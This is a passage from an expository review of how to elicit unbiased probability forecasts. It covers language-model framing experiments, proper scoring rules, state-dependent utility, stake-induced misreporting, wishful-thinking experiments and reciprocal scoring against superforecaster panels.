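This remedy needs a known probability, but forecasters are asked for probabilities that nobody knows. The nearest equivalent is to ask about every possible outcome and rescale the answers so that they add up to 100%. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tried this with four models on questions with three possible outcomes. The average error was 8.7 points when the prompt required the answers to add up to 100%, 7.4 when the model answered freely and the researcher rescaled afterwards,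 and 7.0 when each outcome had its own session before rescaling. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. Rescaling can't correct a model that has moved ten points from one outcome to another, because its answers already add up to 100%.

Jhang also tested whether asking for several estimates reduces bias. In the framing questions, the prompt gave either the success rates or the failure rates of two groups, and the model had to work out the overall success rate. The framing gap is the difference between its answers to the two versions. Other questions asked the model to update a probability in the light of new evidence. Both kinds had exact answers, so accuracy could be checked. The results, in percentage points, were:

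| What the prompt asked for | Framing gap | Error on updating questions |
|---|---|---|
| One direct estimate | 9.22 | 5.05 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Several estimates | 0.16 | 7.75 |
| Several estimates with weights | 4.04 | 10.51 |

Asking for several estimates almost closed the framing gap but made the updating answers worse, which a researcher who checked only whether the two versions matched would have missed. Step-by-step arithmetic did best on both measures, but these were arithmetic problems, and no such calculation gives the probability of a war or a pandemic.

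Asking the models for weights unexpectedly led them to produce worse estimates. Given the same set of estimates, it made almost no difference whether Jhang used the weights or ignored them.

Telling a model to disregard something can also make it overcorrect. Another of Jhang's experiments gave models the outcome of a situation and instructed them to ignore it and predict from the situation alone. Four of the model set-ups then gave that outcome a lower probability, on average, than they had before learning it. Jhang does not identify the cause, but the wording of the question may have contributed. Anyone who plans to tell a model to "ignore how bad the outcome would be" should check that its probabilities don't end up too low.

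### A test of severity

None of these experiments measures the severity effect. Asking about passing and then about failing changes which outcome the question names. Gain and loss frames describe the same outcome in different words, and Zhang and colleagues had two people check every scenario to make sure that neither version sounded more severe. A severity test would need pairs of equally likely events whose consequences differ in severity. A model could do well on framing tests and still give a higher probability to a valve failure that would drown people than to the same failure where it would only wet a carpet.

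As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied only the severity of an event and recorded the probability a language model gives for it, though three studies come close.

Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots what words such as "rare" and "common" mean as numbers, and varied how serious the medical condition was and how anxious the patient sounded. One or both factors changed the numbers significantly for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word. The main text does not say whether serious conditions raised or lowered the numbers. Serious conditions tend to be rarer, so a lower number for "common" could be a sensible reading of the word when the condition is serious.

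*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) controlled the evidence better by giving nine models identical sets of probabilities and asking for a verbal label, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The high-stakes versions said the probabilities concerned floods, cancer or drug reactions, and the low-stakes versions said they concerned restaurants or the northern lights. Stakes had no systematic effect on the models' calibration scores, but those scores mainly reflect whether stronger words go with higher numbers. A model that always used a label one step stronger for floods than for equally likely northern lights would still keep its labels in the right order, so it could score equally well in both settings.

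*CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) presents scenarios in low-stakes and high-stakes versions that call for the same professional conduct. Across 12 models, scores for appropriate action differed by an average of 10.3 points between the two versions. Stakes affect what models advise, but the study did not ask the models for probabilities.

A simple direct test would give a model a valve's patchy maintenance record and ask for the chance that the valve fails within a year. In different sessions, the valve would protect an empty car park, a shop's stockroom or a hospital ward. Every prompt would explain that valves were assigned to locations by lottery, so the location gives no evidence about the valve's condition. Half the prompts would add that an engineer will use the estimate to decide whether to replace the valve, because asymmetric loss predicts that location will affect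 the estimate more in those prompts. Using simulated valves with known failure rates would make it possible to check the estimates' accuracy, and a separate question would check whether the model rates the hospital flood as worse.

The researchers should also count refusals in each version. Jackson and colleagues found that chatbots declined to give a number more often when the condition was severe, so dropping the refusals could bias the comparison. Sixty maintenance records would probably be enough. With that many, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an average severity gap of 2.5 points if the gap varied between records as much as GPT-5.4's score varied between scenarios in *OptimismBench*.

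## Paying for accuracy when the forecaster has a stake in the outcome

A forecaster who adds a safety margin to the probability of a disaster usually loses nothing by it. Paying for accuracy under the right rule makes the margin cost the forecaster money. But a disaster can also change how much money is worth to the forecaster, and the same rule may then reward reporting a probability different from the one the forecaster believes.

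### The quadratic rule

The most common payment is the quadratic scoring rule, a version of which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. Suppose a forecaster can earn up to £100 and reports a probability q, written as a fraction. The payment is:

- £100 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if the event happens
- £100 × (1 − q²) if it doesn't

A slightly higher report raises the first payment at a rate proportional to 1 − q and lowers the second at a rate proportional to q. If the judged probability is p, raising the report pays as long as p × (1 − q) is greater than (1 − p) × q. The two sides are equal only when q = p, so the forecaster expects to earn most by reporting the judged probability. That makes the rule proper. For a forecaster who judges the probability to be 10%, the payments are:

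| Reported probability | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £0 | £100 | £90.00 |
| 10% | £19 | £99 | £91.00 |
| 16% | £29.44 | £97.44 | £90.64 |
| 25% | £43.75 | £93.75 | £88.75 |

The rule also settles which number counts as the best estimate, because it pays best for the mean.

However, the incentive to avoid small misreports is weak. A forecaster who believes p but reports q loses £100 × (q − p)² on average, so saying 16% instead of 10% costs only 36p.

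The calculation assumes that forecasters care only about their expected earnings. Most people also dislike risk, and Armantier and Treich (2010) proved in *Eliciting Beliefs* that this pulls reports towards 50% under any proper rule that pays a report of 50% the same whether or not the event happens, because a report nearer 50% narrows the gap between the two payments. Someone who values £100 only twice as much as £25 would do best to report about 17% when they judge the probability to be 10%. Risk aversion alone would make the answers to both questions in a matched pair too high, so it would not look like a severity effect when the two are compared.

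### When the event changes the value of money

Now suppose that a pound is worth m times as much to the forecaster if the event happens as it is if the event doesn't happen. This is state-dependent utility. The forecaster weights the first payment by m × p instead of p, and the best report satisfies m × p × (1 − q) = (1 − p) × q, or

q / (1 − q) = m × p / (1 − p).

The reported odds are m times the judged odds. If the judged probability is 10%, the judged odds are 1 to 9, and the best reports are:

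| Value of money if the event happens (m) | Best report |
|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 25% |
| The same | 10% |
| A quarter as much | 2.7% |
| Nothing | 0% |

An m of 3 could describe a householder with £300,000, of which £200,000 is an uninsured house on a flood plain. If the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to wealth, a pound is worth three times as much after the flood as without it. An m of a quarter could describe a disaster that empties the shops, so that money buys little. If the event would leave nobody to spend the money, m is zero. The forecaster then earns something useful only if the event doesn't happen, so they do best by reporting 0%, however likely they think it is.

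The forecasters in the table are only responding to the payment; they have not misjudged the probability and are not trying to influence anyone. Switching to another proper rule doesn't help, because weighting one outcome by m has the same effect as believing a different probability, and every proper rule elicits that probability instead. Paying more doesn't help either, because m multiplies large payments as well as small ones.

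If the payer knew m, they could cancel its effect by dividing the payment for the event by m. The householder would receive a third of the usual amount after a flood, and the person facing empty shops would receive four times the usual amount. No multiplier works when m is zero. But the payer rarely knows m and can't work it out from the report. A forecaster who says 25% may believe 25% and have an m of 1, believe 10% and have an m of 3, or believe 57% and have an m of a quarter.

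Paying for accuracy can therefore create a severity gap in a matched pair that had none. Suppose the householder gives a 10% chance to a flood that would soak the lawn and the same chance to one that would destroy the house. Under the quadratic rule, the householder's best reports are 10% for the first flood and 25% for the second. If a disaster would instead make money less useful, the best report for it would be lower than for the mild event, which could hide a real severity effect.

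One response to the problem of extinction is to pay the forecaster first. A lender could give the forecaster £100 now, and the forecaster would repay a larger sum in ten years if the disaster hasn't happened. The money is useful today whatever happens later, so how much a forecaster will agree to repay gives some information about their beliefs. But someone who agrees to repay £200 may think the disaster has a 50% chance of happening, or may think it has no chance and be happy to borrow at 7% a year. Another response is to reward forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers, which doesn't require waiting for the event.

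### The no-stakes condition

Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the theory of subjective probability, thought small payments would solve the problem of risk aversion, because people value small changes in wealth almost in proportion to their size. He called this the hypothesis of rigidity. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that small payments are not enough and that the forecaster's fortune, apart from the payment for the forecast, must also be independent of the event. Small payments are not enough because, in the formula above, shrinking them makes risk aversion matter less but leaves m unchanged.

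Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, examined three ways of eliciting a probability: lotteries, scoring rules, and promissory notes, which pay a fixed sum if the event happens and which the forecaster has to price. All three work if each extra pound is always worth the same to the forecaster. If its worth varies, lotteries still work provided that the forecaster has no stake in the outcome, while scoring rules and notes work only in the limit as the payments approach zero. If its worth varies and the forecaster also has a stake, all three can give the wrong answer.

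Armantier and Treich find that shrinking the payments need not bring reports closer to beliefs, which seems to contradict the result about small payments. The difference comes from their assumption that the forecaster has no other wealth. Someone who thinks of a £1 payment as a tiny addition to their savings will be almost risk-neutral about it, but someone who thinks about the payment in isolation may be as cautious with small payments as with large ones.

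Trading in a market can make a forecaster's best report very different from their belief. Suppose traders can buy and sell a contract that pays £1 after a flood, and its price settles at 20p. A risk-averse trader who thinks the chance of a flood is 10% sells contracts, which makes them poorer if the flood comes and so raises their m. They stop selling when m reaches 2.25, because their odds multiplied by m then equal the odds implied by the price. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% buys contracts until their m has fallen to 0.375. If someone then pays both traders a small amount for accuracy, the formula gives 20% as the best report for each, so their forecasts don't show that they disagree. Kadane and colleagues also found particularly extreme results in an example with a market at equilibrium.

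Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane also argue that fair betting odds need not be degrees of belief at all. Suppose the pound will be worth $1 if a financial crisis occurs and $2 if it doesn't, and that a trader is indifferent between winning £1 in a crisis and winning £1 without one. In pounds, the trader's fair odds imply a 50% chance of a crisis. But $1 is worth £1 in a crisis and only 50p otherwise, so the same trader would value a $1 prize twice as much if it came in a crisis, and the fair odds in dollars imply a 67% chance. We can't tell from the trader's choices which currency, if either, has the same value to them in both cases. The bets identify only the product of the judged odds and the relative value of money in the two cases, so separating them requires an assumption about value.

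In an experiment by Armantier and Treich, people's stakes in an event affected the probabilities they reported. Participants gave probabilities for various results from rolling two ten-sided dice, and were paid by the quadratic rule. Some also received a bonus if the event happened, which made extra money less valuable to a risk-averse person in that case. As the formula predicts, they reported significantly lower probabilities. In other groups, people could also bet on the event, and those who bet more gave more distorted reports. The effects went in the directions the theory predicts, though their sizes did not match it perfectly. Because dice rolls are not frightening, the result shows that people respond to money even when dread is absent.

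Raising the payments in the same experiment made reports less accurate, which suggests that larger sums made people more cautious. Without payment, reports were less biased but noisier. The average report from an unpaid group may therefore be more accurate than that from a paid group, even though individual reports are less reliable.

### Other ways to pay

Economists have proposed several payments that work even for people who dislike risk. One is to pay in lottery tickets. Instead of £19, the forecaster receives a 19% chance of winning £100. The only possible results are winning and not winning, so a forecaster who wants to win maximises the chance. Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, proved that fixed sums of money can't elicit the forecaster's belief when the payer doesn't know their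 attitude to risk. The payer sees only whether the event happened, which isn't enough to work out both the belief and the attitude. According to the same paper, experiments disagree about whether lottery tickets make people behave as if they were risk-neutral.

Paying the householder in lottery tickets doesn't remove their stake in the outcome. A £100 prize is still worth three times as much to them after a flood as it is without one, so if they think the chance of a flood is 10%, their best report is still 25%.

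In the mechanism that Edi Karni proposed in 2009, the forecaster reports a probability and a computer draws a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is no higher than the report, the forecaster gets a bet that wins a prize if the event happens. If the number is higher, the forecaster gets a lottery with that percentage chance of winning the same prize. Suppose you think the event has a 10% chance but report 16%, and the computer draws 13. You get the bet, which you think has a 10% chance of winning, when an honest report would have given you a 13% chance. If you report 5% and the computer draws 7, you get a 7% chance instead of 10%. Misreporting can lower your chance of winning but never raise it, so honesty is best whatever your attitude to risk.

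For the householder, though, the bet on a flood has a 10% chance of paying a prize worth three times the usual amount, so its value is 0.3. A lottery with chance z can pay out whether or not there is a flood, so its value is z × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1), or 1.2z. The householder prefers the bet until z reaches 25%, so the best report is again 25%.

*Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2015) addresses a different problem, that people mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. In an earlier experiment with 93 people, participants reported exactly 50% in 15.3% of cases, although that was the right answer in only 5%. Offerman and Palley explain this with a version of the quadratic rule in which a report of 50% always scores zero. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.16 from reporting 70%. In their model, however, the possible disappointment counts for so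 much that this report feels like a loss of 0.17, which makes the certain zero from reporting 50% more attractive.

Their solution is to divide all negative scores by a number L, which they estimated from published studies of how strongly people dislike losses. In their experiment this brought reports very close to the true probabilities, and estimating a separate L for each person gave no improvement. For reports below 50%, the negative score applies if the event happens, so L changes the same payment that the correction for m would. A payer could therefore adjust L to allow for a stake, but would have to know its size, and studies of how people feel about losing a few pounds don't measure what money would be worth to them after a flood.

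An insurance game, played before people have any private information about the event, can in theory deal with both stakes and risk aversion. If people play it perfectly, they will afterwards treat lottery tickets as if a prize had the same value whether or not the event happens, and as if they all shared a known starting probability. A scoring rule that awards tickets then elicits that starting probability, updated by any new evidence they receive. Suppose the starting probability of a flood is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a forecaster sees evidence that is twice as likely if a flood is coming as if it is not. The odds double to 1 to 2, and the forecaster reports 33%.

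The players in this game must reason like ideal statisticians, work out an equilibrium and agree on a starting probability before seeing any evidence. For an unprecedented disaster, they often disagree about that starting probability. Insurance also cannot make a prize equally valuable in both cases to people who would be dead in one of them.

### Forecasters who care about the decision

The stakes so far came from the event itself. A forecaster may also gain or lose from what other people do with the forecast, like the resident who wants the council to build a levee. Larger payments do help with this kind of stake. Suppose each percentage point added to the reported flood risk is worth 10p to the resident, because it makes the levee slightly more likely. Under the £100 quadratic rule, the resident does best by overstating the risk by five points. If each point is worth £1 instead, the best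 overstatement is 50 points. Doubling the maximum payment halves the overstatement, but reducing it from 50 points to one would take a maximum payment of £5,000.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) offers a more exact remedy for cases where the payer knows what the forecaster stands to gain. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor books it. Say the kickback is £50 and the mayor will book the hall if the chance of rain is at least 40%. Under the £100 rule, even a forecaster who is certain that it will stay dry does best by reporting 40%, because he loses £16 for inaccuracy but gains the £50 kickback. Every forecaster who believes the chance is below 40% reports 40%,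 so the mayor learns very little.

Boutilier's compensation rule subtracts the forecaster's benefit from the payment. The mayor pays the usual quadratic score but deducts £50 if she books the hall. The forecaster's total then depends only on accuracy. Boutilier proved that every payment that makes honesty optimal here is a proper score minus what the forecaster gains from the decision. The mayor doesn't have to reveal the 40% threshold in advance.

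The forecaster may refuse these terms, since declining to forecast might still lead to a booking and a £50 kickback. To guarantee participation, the mayor has to offer at least the most the forecaster could gain from a change of decision. The mayor can afford that when the gain is a kickback, but not when it is a levee that protects the forecaster's home. Boutilier advises choosing experts who want the same decisions as the payer, or who don't care much either way.

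The mayor also has to know the size of the kickback. Suppose she knows what each decision is worth to the forecaster only to within a £1 range, and always deducts the same point in that range, such as the middle. The forecaster can then gain at most £1 by misreporting. Under the £100 quadratic rule, that is enough to offset the expected loss from an error of up to ten percentage points. The error is likely to occur close to the 40% threshold, where it does the mayor least harm because the two venues are almost equally good.

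The mayor's problem is easier than the council's because she can't change the weather. A levee changes whether the town floods, so the council would have to pay for a forecast of something the levee doesn't affect, such as the height of the river upstream. It would also have to account for m, because the resident's house may be at risk whatever the council decides.

### What people make of the rules

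All these remedies assume that people understand the payment and respond to it as the theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized scoring rule, the lottery-ticket version of the quadratic rule, which many economists regard as the state of the art. Telling participants more about the incentives made them less truthful. When participants chose directly between the pairs of winning chances that the rule offers, most didn't choose the pair that is best in theory. Their errors tended towards the centre of the scale.

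In an earlier version of the work, *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) reported error rates above 40% when participants had full information about the incentives. Only 15% of these participants were consistently truthful. Attempts to correct their misunderstanding helped somewhat, but people were most truthful when the researchers withheld the incentive figures altogether.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance of happening. Reporting 10% gives them a 19% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 99% chance if it doesn't. Reporting 20% changes these to 36% and 96%. This lowers their overall chance of winning from 91% to 90%, because they are nine times as likely to lose the three percentage points as to gain the 17. Someone who compares only the sizes of the gain and the loss could wrongly conclude that reporting 20% is better.

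Other rules have the same problem. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that revealing the incentives of a mechanism like Karni's also increased false reports, even though people spent as much time on the task. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviewed the experiments and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

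Most disaster forecasts are well below 50%, so errors towards 50% raise them. A researcher who explained the rule in detail and then found high estimates for a pandemic could easily mistake this error for an effect of the pandemic's severity. It is therefore sensible to tell forecasters that honest reports earn the most, and to show the formula only to those who ask. The risk of confusion is also a reason against more elaborate remedies, such as correcting for m or for a kickback, because they add numbers to a payment that people already misread in its simplest form.

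### Shocks and losses

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) provides the most relevant evidence on whether payment changes judgments of bad outcomes. In five experiments, 1,714 people saw patterns of two types and were paid for identifying the type correctly. In each trial, one type could bring an electric shock or a loss of money, and the other was safe. The threat switched between the two types, so a general preference for one answer could not explain the result. In the first four experiments, a threatening pattern brought the shock or loss with a probability of one third, whatever the participant answered.

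In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and judged whether it tilted left or right. The researchers set each person's shock to a strength that the person rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. The later experiments were online and used monetary losses. The gap in the table is the percentage of safe patterns that people identified correctly minus the percentage for threatening patterns.

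| Experiment | People | Task | Threat | Bonus for accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Shock | €1 or €20 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Majority colour of 100 dots | Losing £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 |
| 5, loss version | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.50 | £1 | about 14 |
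| 5, gain version | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Missing a gain of £0.50 | £1 | about −5 |

People were worse at recognising a pattern when it was bad news. Engelmann and colleagues call this wishful thinking, and it is the opposite of a severity effect. It was strongest for the patterns that were hardest to identify. The first experiment also measured probabilities directly: it asked people how confident they were and paid them through a mechanism like Karni's. On average, they put the probability that they had seen the threatening pattern at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%.

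In the model that Engelmann and colleagues started from, people trade the comfort of a hopeful belief against the money it costs them. The gap should then equal

2σqZ / (M + 2λ),

where σ is how much the person suffers from anxiety, q is the chance that a threatening pattern brings the shock, Z is how bad the shock is and M is the size of the bonus. The last term, λ, is how hard it is to deceive oneself, which increases as the pattern becomes clearer. A larger bonus should reduce the gap and a worse outcome should widen it.

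The bonus didn't work as predicted. In Experiment 2, the gap was 16.6 points with a bonus of 10p and 17.0 with a bonus of £8. In Experiment 3, the larger bonus was 200 times the smaller one, but judging by the standard error, it reduced the gap by at most about 1.6 points. People did notice the money, since they took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder when the bonus was large. But the pattern had already vanished from the screen by then, so the extra concentration was of little use.

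In Experiment 4, the dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so anyone who wanted the bonus could improve their accuracy by counting them. The larger bonus raised accuracy by about 1.6 points overall. It also significantly reduced the gap among the 38% who said they sometimes counted, but not among the 53% who said they never did. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time and had no significant gap to begin with. People chose whether to count, so comparing these groups gives weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would, but the results fit the finding in all four experiments that people show less wishful thinking when the evidence is clearer.

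Experiment 5 offered two groups the same payments, described differently. One group started with £16 and lost 50p for each threatening pattern, while the other started with nothing and gained 50p for each good one. The loss group was wishful, and the gain group was slightly pessimistic. The stakes were financially identical, so a difference in m can't explain why the groups went in opposite directions. It may still explain the gain group's pessimism, because a person who bets on the bad pattern has some chance of a bonus to make up for the missed gain. The pessimism was small and no longer significant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking.

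Individuals also differed reliably. A person's gap in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their gap in the other half, and some people consistently leaned towards the bad news.

These results are hard to reconcile with the severity effect. Nobody in these experiments could do anything about the threat, so asymmetric loss gave them no reason to lean towards the bad outcome, and a hopeful belief made the wait of up to eight seconds more pleasant. That could explain why they differed from the people who judged the orchard. But the players who stood to lose £5 in the counter game couldn't protect themselves either, and they gave higher probabilities in the first of those two studies. The tasks also differ in many other ways, including the brief flashes and the dozens of repeated trials, so no single explanation stands out.

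### Whether payment would remove the severity effect

Paying for accuracy should work best when severity changes only the probability people report. If it has also changed what they believe, payment could still help by making them look at the evidence more carefully, as it did for the people who sometimes counted dots. Most questions about disasters have no equivalent of counting the dots, although a forecaster with more time and money can look for better evidence.

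Two of the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues come close to crossing payment with a matched pair. In Experiment 1, participants gave probabilities for the same patterns with and without the threat of a shock, at two levels of bonus. Experiment 2 crossed the bonus with the size of the loss. Raising the loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious and widened the gap by about 2.7 points, but the uncertainty runs from one point narrower to six points wider. Both experiments found wishful thinking, so neither can show whether payment would reduce an effect in the other direction.

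No study appears to have added payment for accuracy to a matched pair that produces a severity effect. The orchard would be a good place to start, because an imaginary poisoning doesn't change the value of anyone's money. Researchers could randomly assign people to the poisonous or the sour apples, and to a flat fee or a payment for accuracy. They know the proportion of bad trees, so they could pay everyone immediately. They could also tell participants that honest answers earn the most, without showing them a formula. If payment closed the gap between estimates for poisonous and sour apples, that would suggest severity changes mainly what people report. If people took no more care and the gap stayed the same, severity would more likely be affecting what they believe.

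The obstacle is the size of the study, which would need about 2,000 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that payment had completely removed a three-point gap. This assumes that answers would vary as much as they did in the counter game.

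## Scoring forecasts against other forecasters

An organiser can pay forecasters for accuracy only once the outcome is known, which will be too late for forecasts of extinction or of the year 2100. Some useful questions never get an answer, such as how many people a pandemic would have killed under a policy that no government adopted. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem by paying forecasters to predict the forecasts of another skilled group, which the organiser can collect within days.

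### How reciprocal scoring works

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes the method for forecasting threats to humanity's survival. The organiser recruits superforecasters, people who ranked near the top of earlier forecasting tournaments, and divides them at random into two separate teams. Each person predicts the median of the other team's forecasts, and their prize shrinks as the squared distance between their prediction and that median grows. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as both teams have submitted their final forecasts, because both medians are then known.

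Suppose each forecaster's prize is £100, minus £1 times the square of the gap in percentage points between their forecast and the other team's median. If that median is 4%, a forecast of 4% earns £100, a forecast of 6% earns £96 and a forecast of 12% earns £36.

The score doesn't depend on the true answer, so this method rewards honesty only if forecasters have the right expectations about each other. If you expect the other team to research the question carefully and answer accurately, your own best estimate is also your best guess at their median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a stable Schelling point, an answer that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it.

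An inaccurate answer can be as stable as an accurate one. In an example from Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They can say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. The remedy is to make sure everyone knows that at least one of them, say Anna, will always do the serious modelling. If everyone also expects careful work to lead to the same number, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the work too.

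This argument addresses laziness but not safety margins. Suppose Anna does all the modelling, arrives at 500 million, and then reports 800 million because underestimating a pandemic seems worse to her than overestimating it. If Bob and Charlie expect her to do that, they score best by reporting 800 million too.

The proposal includes several other precautions. Anonymous team membership makes it harder for friends on opposite teams to agree on an answer. Regular contributions to team discussions discourage idleness. Large teams reduce the temptation to ignore evidence in the hope that the other side hasn't found it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%.

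That last temptation is a general weakness of paying people to agree. In theoretical work from 2014, Waggoner and Chen showed that such payments elicit what forecasters know in common. If it is common knowledge that people tend to overstate the risk of disasters, forecasters have a reason to build that tendency into their predictions.

### Accuracy when the answer is known

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested whether the method reduces accuracy by trying it on questions that would soon resolve. In early June 2021, people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the number of new COVID-19 deaths in India, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. For each, they gave a best estimate and four other percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

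The researchers randomly assigned the 1,284 people in the final sample to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes based on accuracy, and another competed for $100 prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third group could win $100 only by lottery. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions. The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the unscored group's mean, so lower numbers are better.

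| Group | People | Error of best estimates | Error of all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

For best estimates, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against outcomes (p = 0.40) and clearly better than no scoring (p = 0.001). The two scored groups had nearly identical medians, but given the reported standard errors, the true difference between the groups could be about 0.14 in either direction, which is most of reciprocal scoring's 0.18 improvement over no scoring.

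Reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse when the researchers counted all five percentiles (p = 0.03), but that measure rewards ranges that are too narrow. It adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome, so a forecaster minimises the expected total by giving the same number five times. The group scored against outcomes gave a narrower typical range on eight of the ten questions and the same range on the other two, so its advantage may not reflect better knowledge.

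People in this experiment were predicting a group they knew to be more accurate than themselves. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods, points out that this gave them a stronger reason to be truthful than predicting people of similar skill would. Two teams of superforecasters predicting each other don't have that advantage.

Karger and colleagues tested that arrangement in August 2020 with two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters. Each forecaster predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the toll. Forecasters earned a bonus if their predictions were close to the other team's median. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020.

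The teams' forecasts of total deaths were much too low. Their combined median for 2020 was about 280,000, but the reported toll was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September, already more than the forecasters' 95th percentile of 300,000 for the whole year. Anyone who had predicted the true toll for 2020 would have missed the other team's median by roughly 100,000 and lost money.

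In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, and put the average difference at 15%. Seven people said they departed from their beliefs because their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate". Four thought the other team might be biased in a particular direction. These numbers are small, but they show that even skilled forecasters with a stated commitment to accuracy sometimes try to match the panel's forecasts instead of reporting what they believe.

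### Whether it removes the severity effect

Reciprocal scoring solves one of the problems with paying for accuracy. Forecasters are paid now, whether or not the disaster later happens, so nobody holds a bet that is worthless after extinction. It also penalises forecasters who add an unusual safety margin to their estimates. If the other team's median is 2%, someone who believes 2% but reports 6% loses £16 under the rule above.

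But if every forecaster privately judges the probability to be 2% and expects the others to say 6%, each expects to earn £84 for answering 2% and £100 for answering 6%. They then all answer 6% and collect the full prize for an answer that none of them believes. An outside observer would see two independent teams agreeing on 6%.

Because its target is a median, reciprocal scoring discourages a severity effect that affects a minority of forecasters and encourages one that affects most of them. Suppose everyone on a team of 11 judges the probability to be 2%, but some add a margin and say 6%. If five do so, the median is still 2% and the payment penalises the margin, but a sixth raises the median to 6%, and the payment then penalises an honest report of 2%.

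Forecasters who care about the truth as well as the prize have some protection. In the model behind the method, a forecaster loses

α × (report − truth)² + π × (report − average of others' reports)²,

where α is how much they care about the truth and π is the size of the incentive to match the others. The best report is a weighted average of the forecaster's own estimate and what they expect the others to say. The model assumes that everyone receives unbiased evidence and expects the same of the others, so the two numbers are equal and honesty is best.

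Suppose a forecaster judges the probability to be 2%, expects the others to say 6%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. Their best report is (2 + 3 × 6)/4, or 5%. If they realise that the others will reason the same way and also say 5%, their best report falls to 4.25%. Repeating the argument eventually brings everyone back to 2%, but this takes many rounds of reasoning, and each person must trust the others to complete them. A larger prize means more rounds are needed, and someone who cares only about the prize stays at 6%.

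Such reasoning does not help if the forecasters have all sincerely come to believe 6%, because the assumption that the evidence is unbiased is then false, and nobody notices.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They also reject a proposal to penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates. They argue that forecasters should give unbiased probabilities and policymakers should allow for the greater harm of underestimation afterwards. This division of labour is right because it avoids counting the severity of the outcome twice. But telling forecasters that both errors count equally doesn't make them feel that the errors are equally bad when the outcome is extinction.

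Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also worry about forecasters with a shared stake in policy. They imagine a team exaggerating the pace of extreme climate events to win support for a carbon tax its members all want. Their safeguard is the team's reputation, which will suffer because exaggerated arguments will make other people's forecasts less accurate. That works for events in the next few years, but not for questions that will never resolve.

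The main defence is therefore choosing the right panel. Superforecasters have good records on short-range questions, but no published experiment appears to have tested them on matched pairs of severe and mild outcomes. Expertise alone may not be enough, since professional weather forecasters in Southeast Asia showed the severity effect.

It might be better to score forecasters against a panel that doesn't know how bad the outcome is. Suppose two groups of engineers use the same maintenance record to estimate the probability that a valve will fail. One group is told that the valve protects a hospital basement and the other that it protects an empty car park. Paying the hospital group to predict the car park group's median would give them a reason not to raise their estimates because of the patients, even if all of them would otherwise have done so. It could also reduce bias in their sincere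 beliefs, by making them consider how the record would look to someone with nothing to fear. This design seems to be untested, and like any matched pair, it wouldn't work for extinction, which has no mild version for the panel to judge.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

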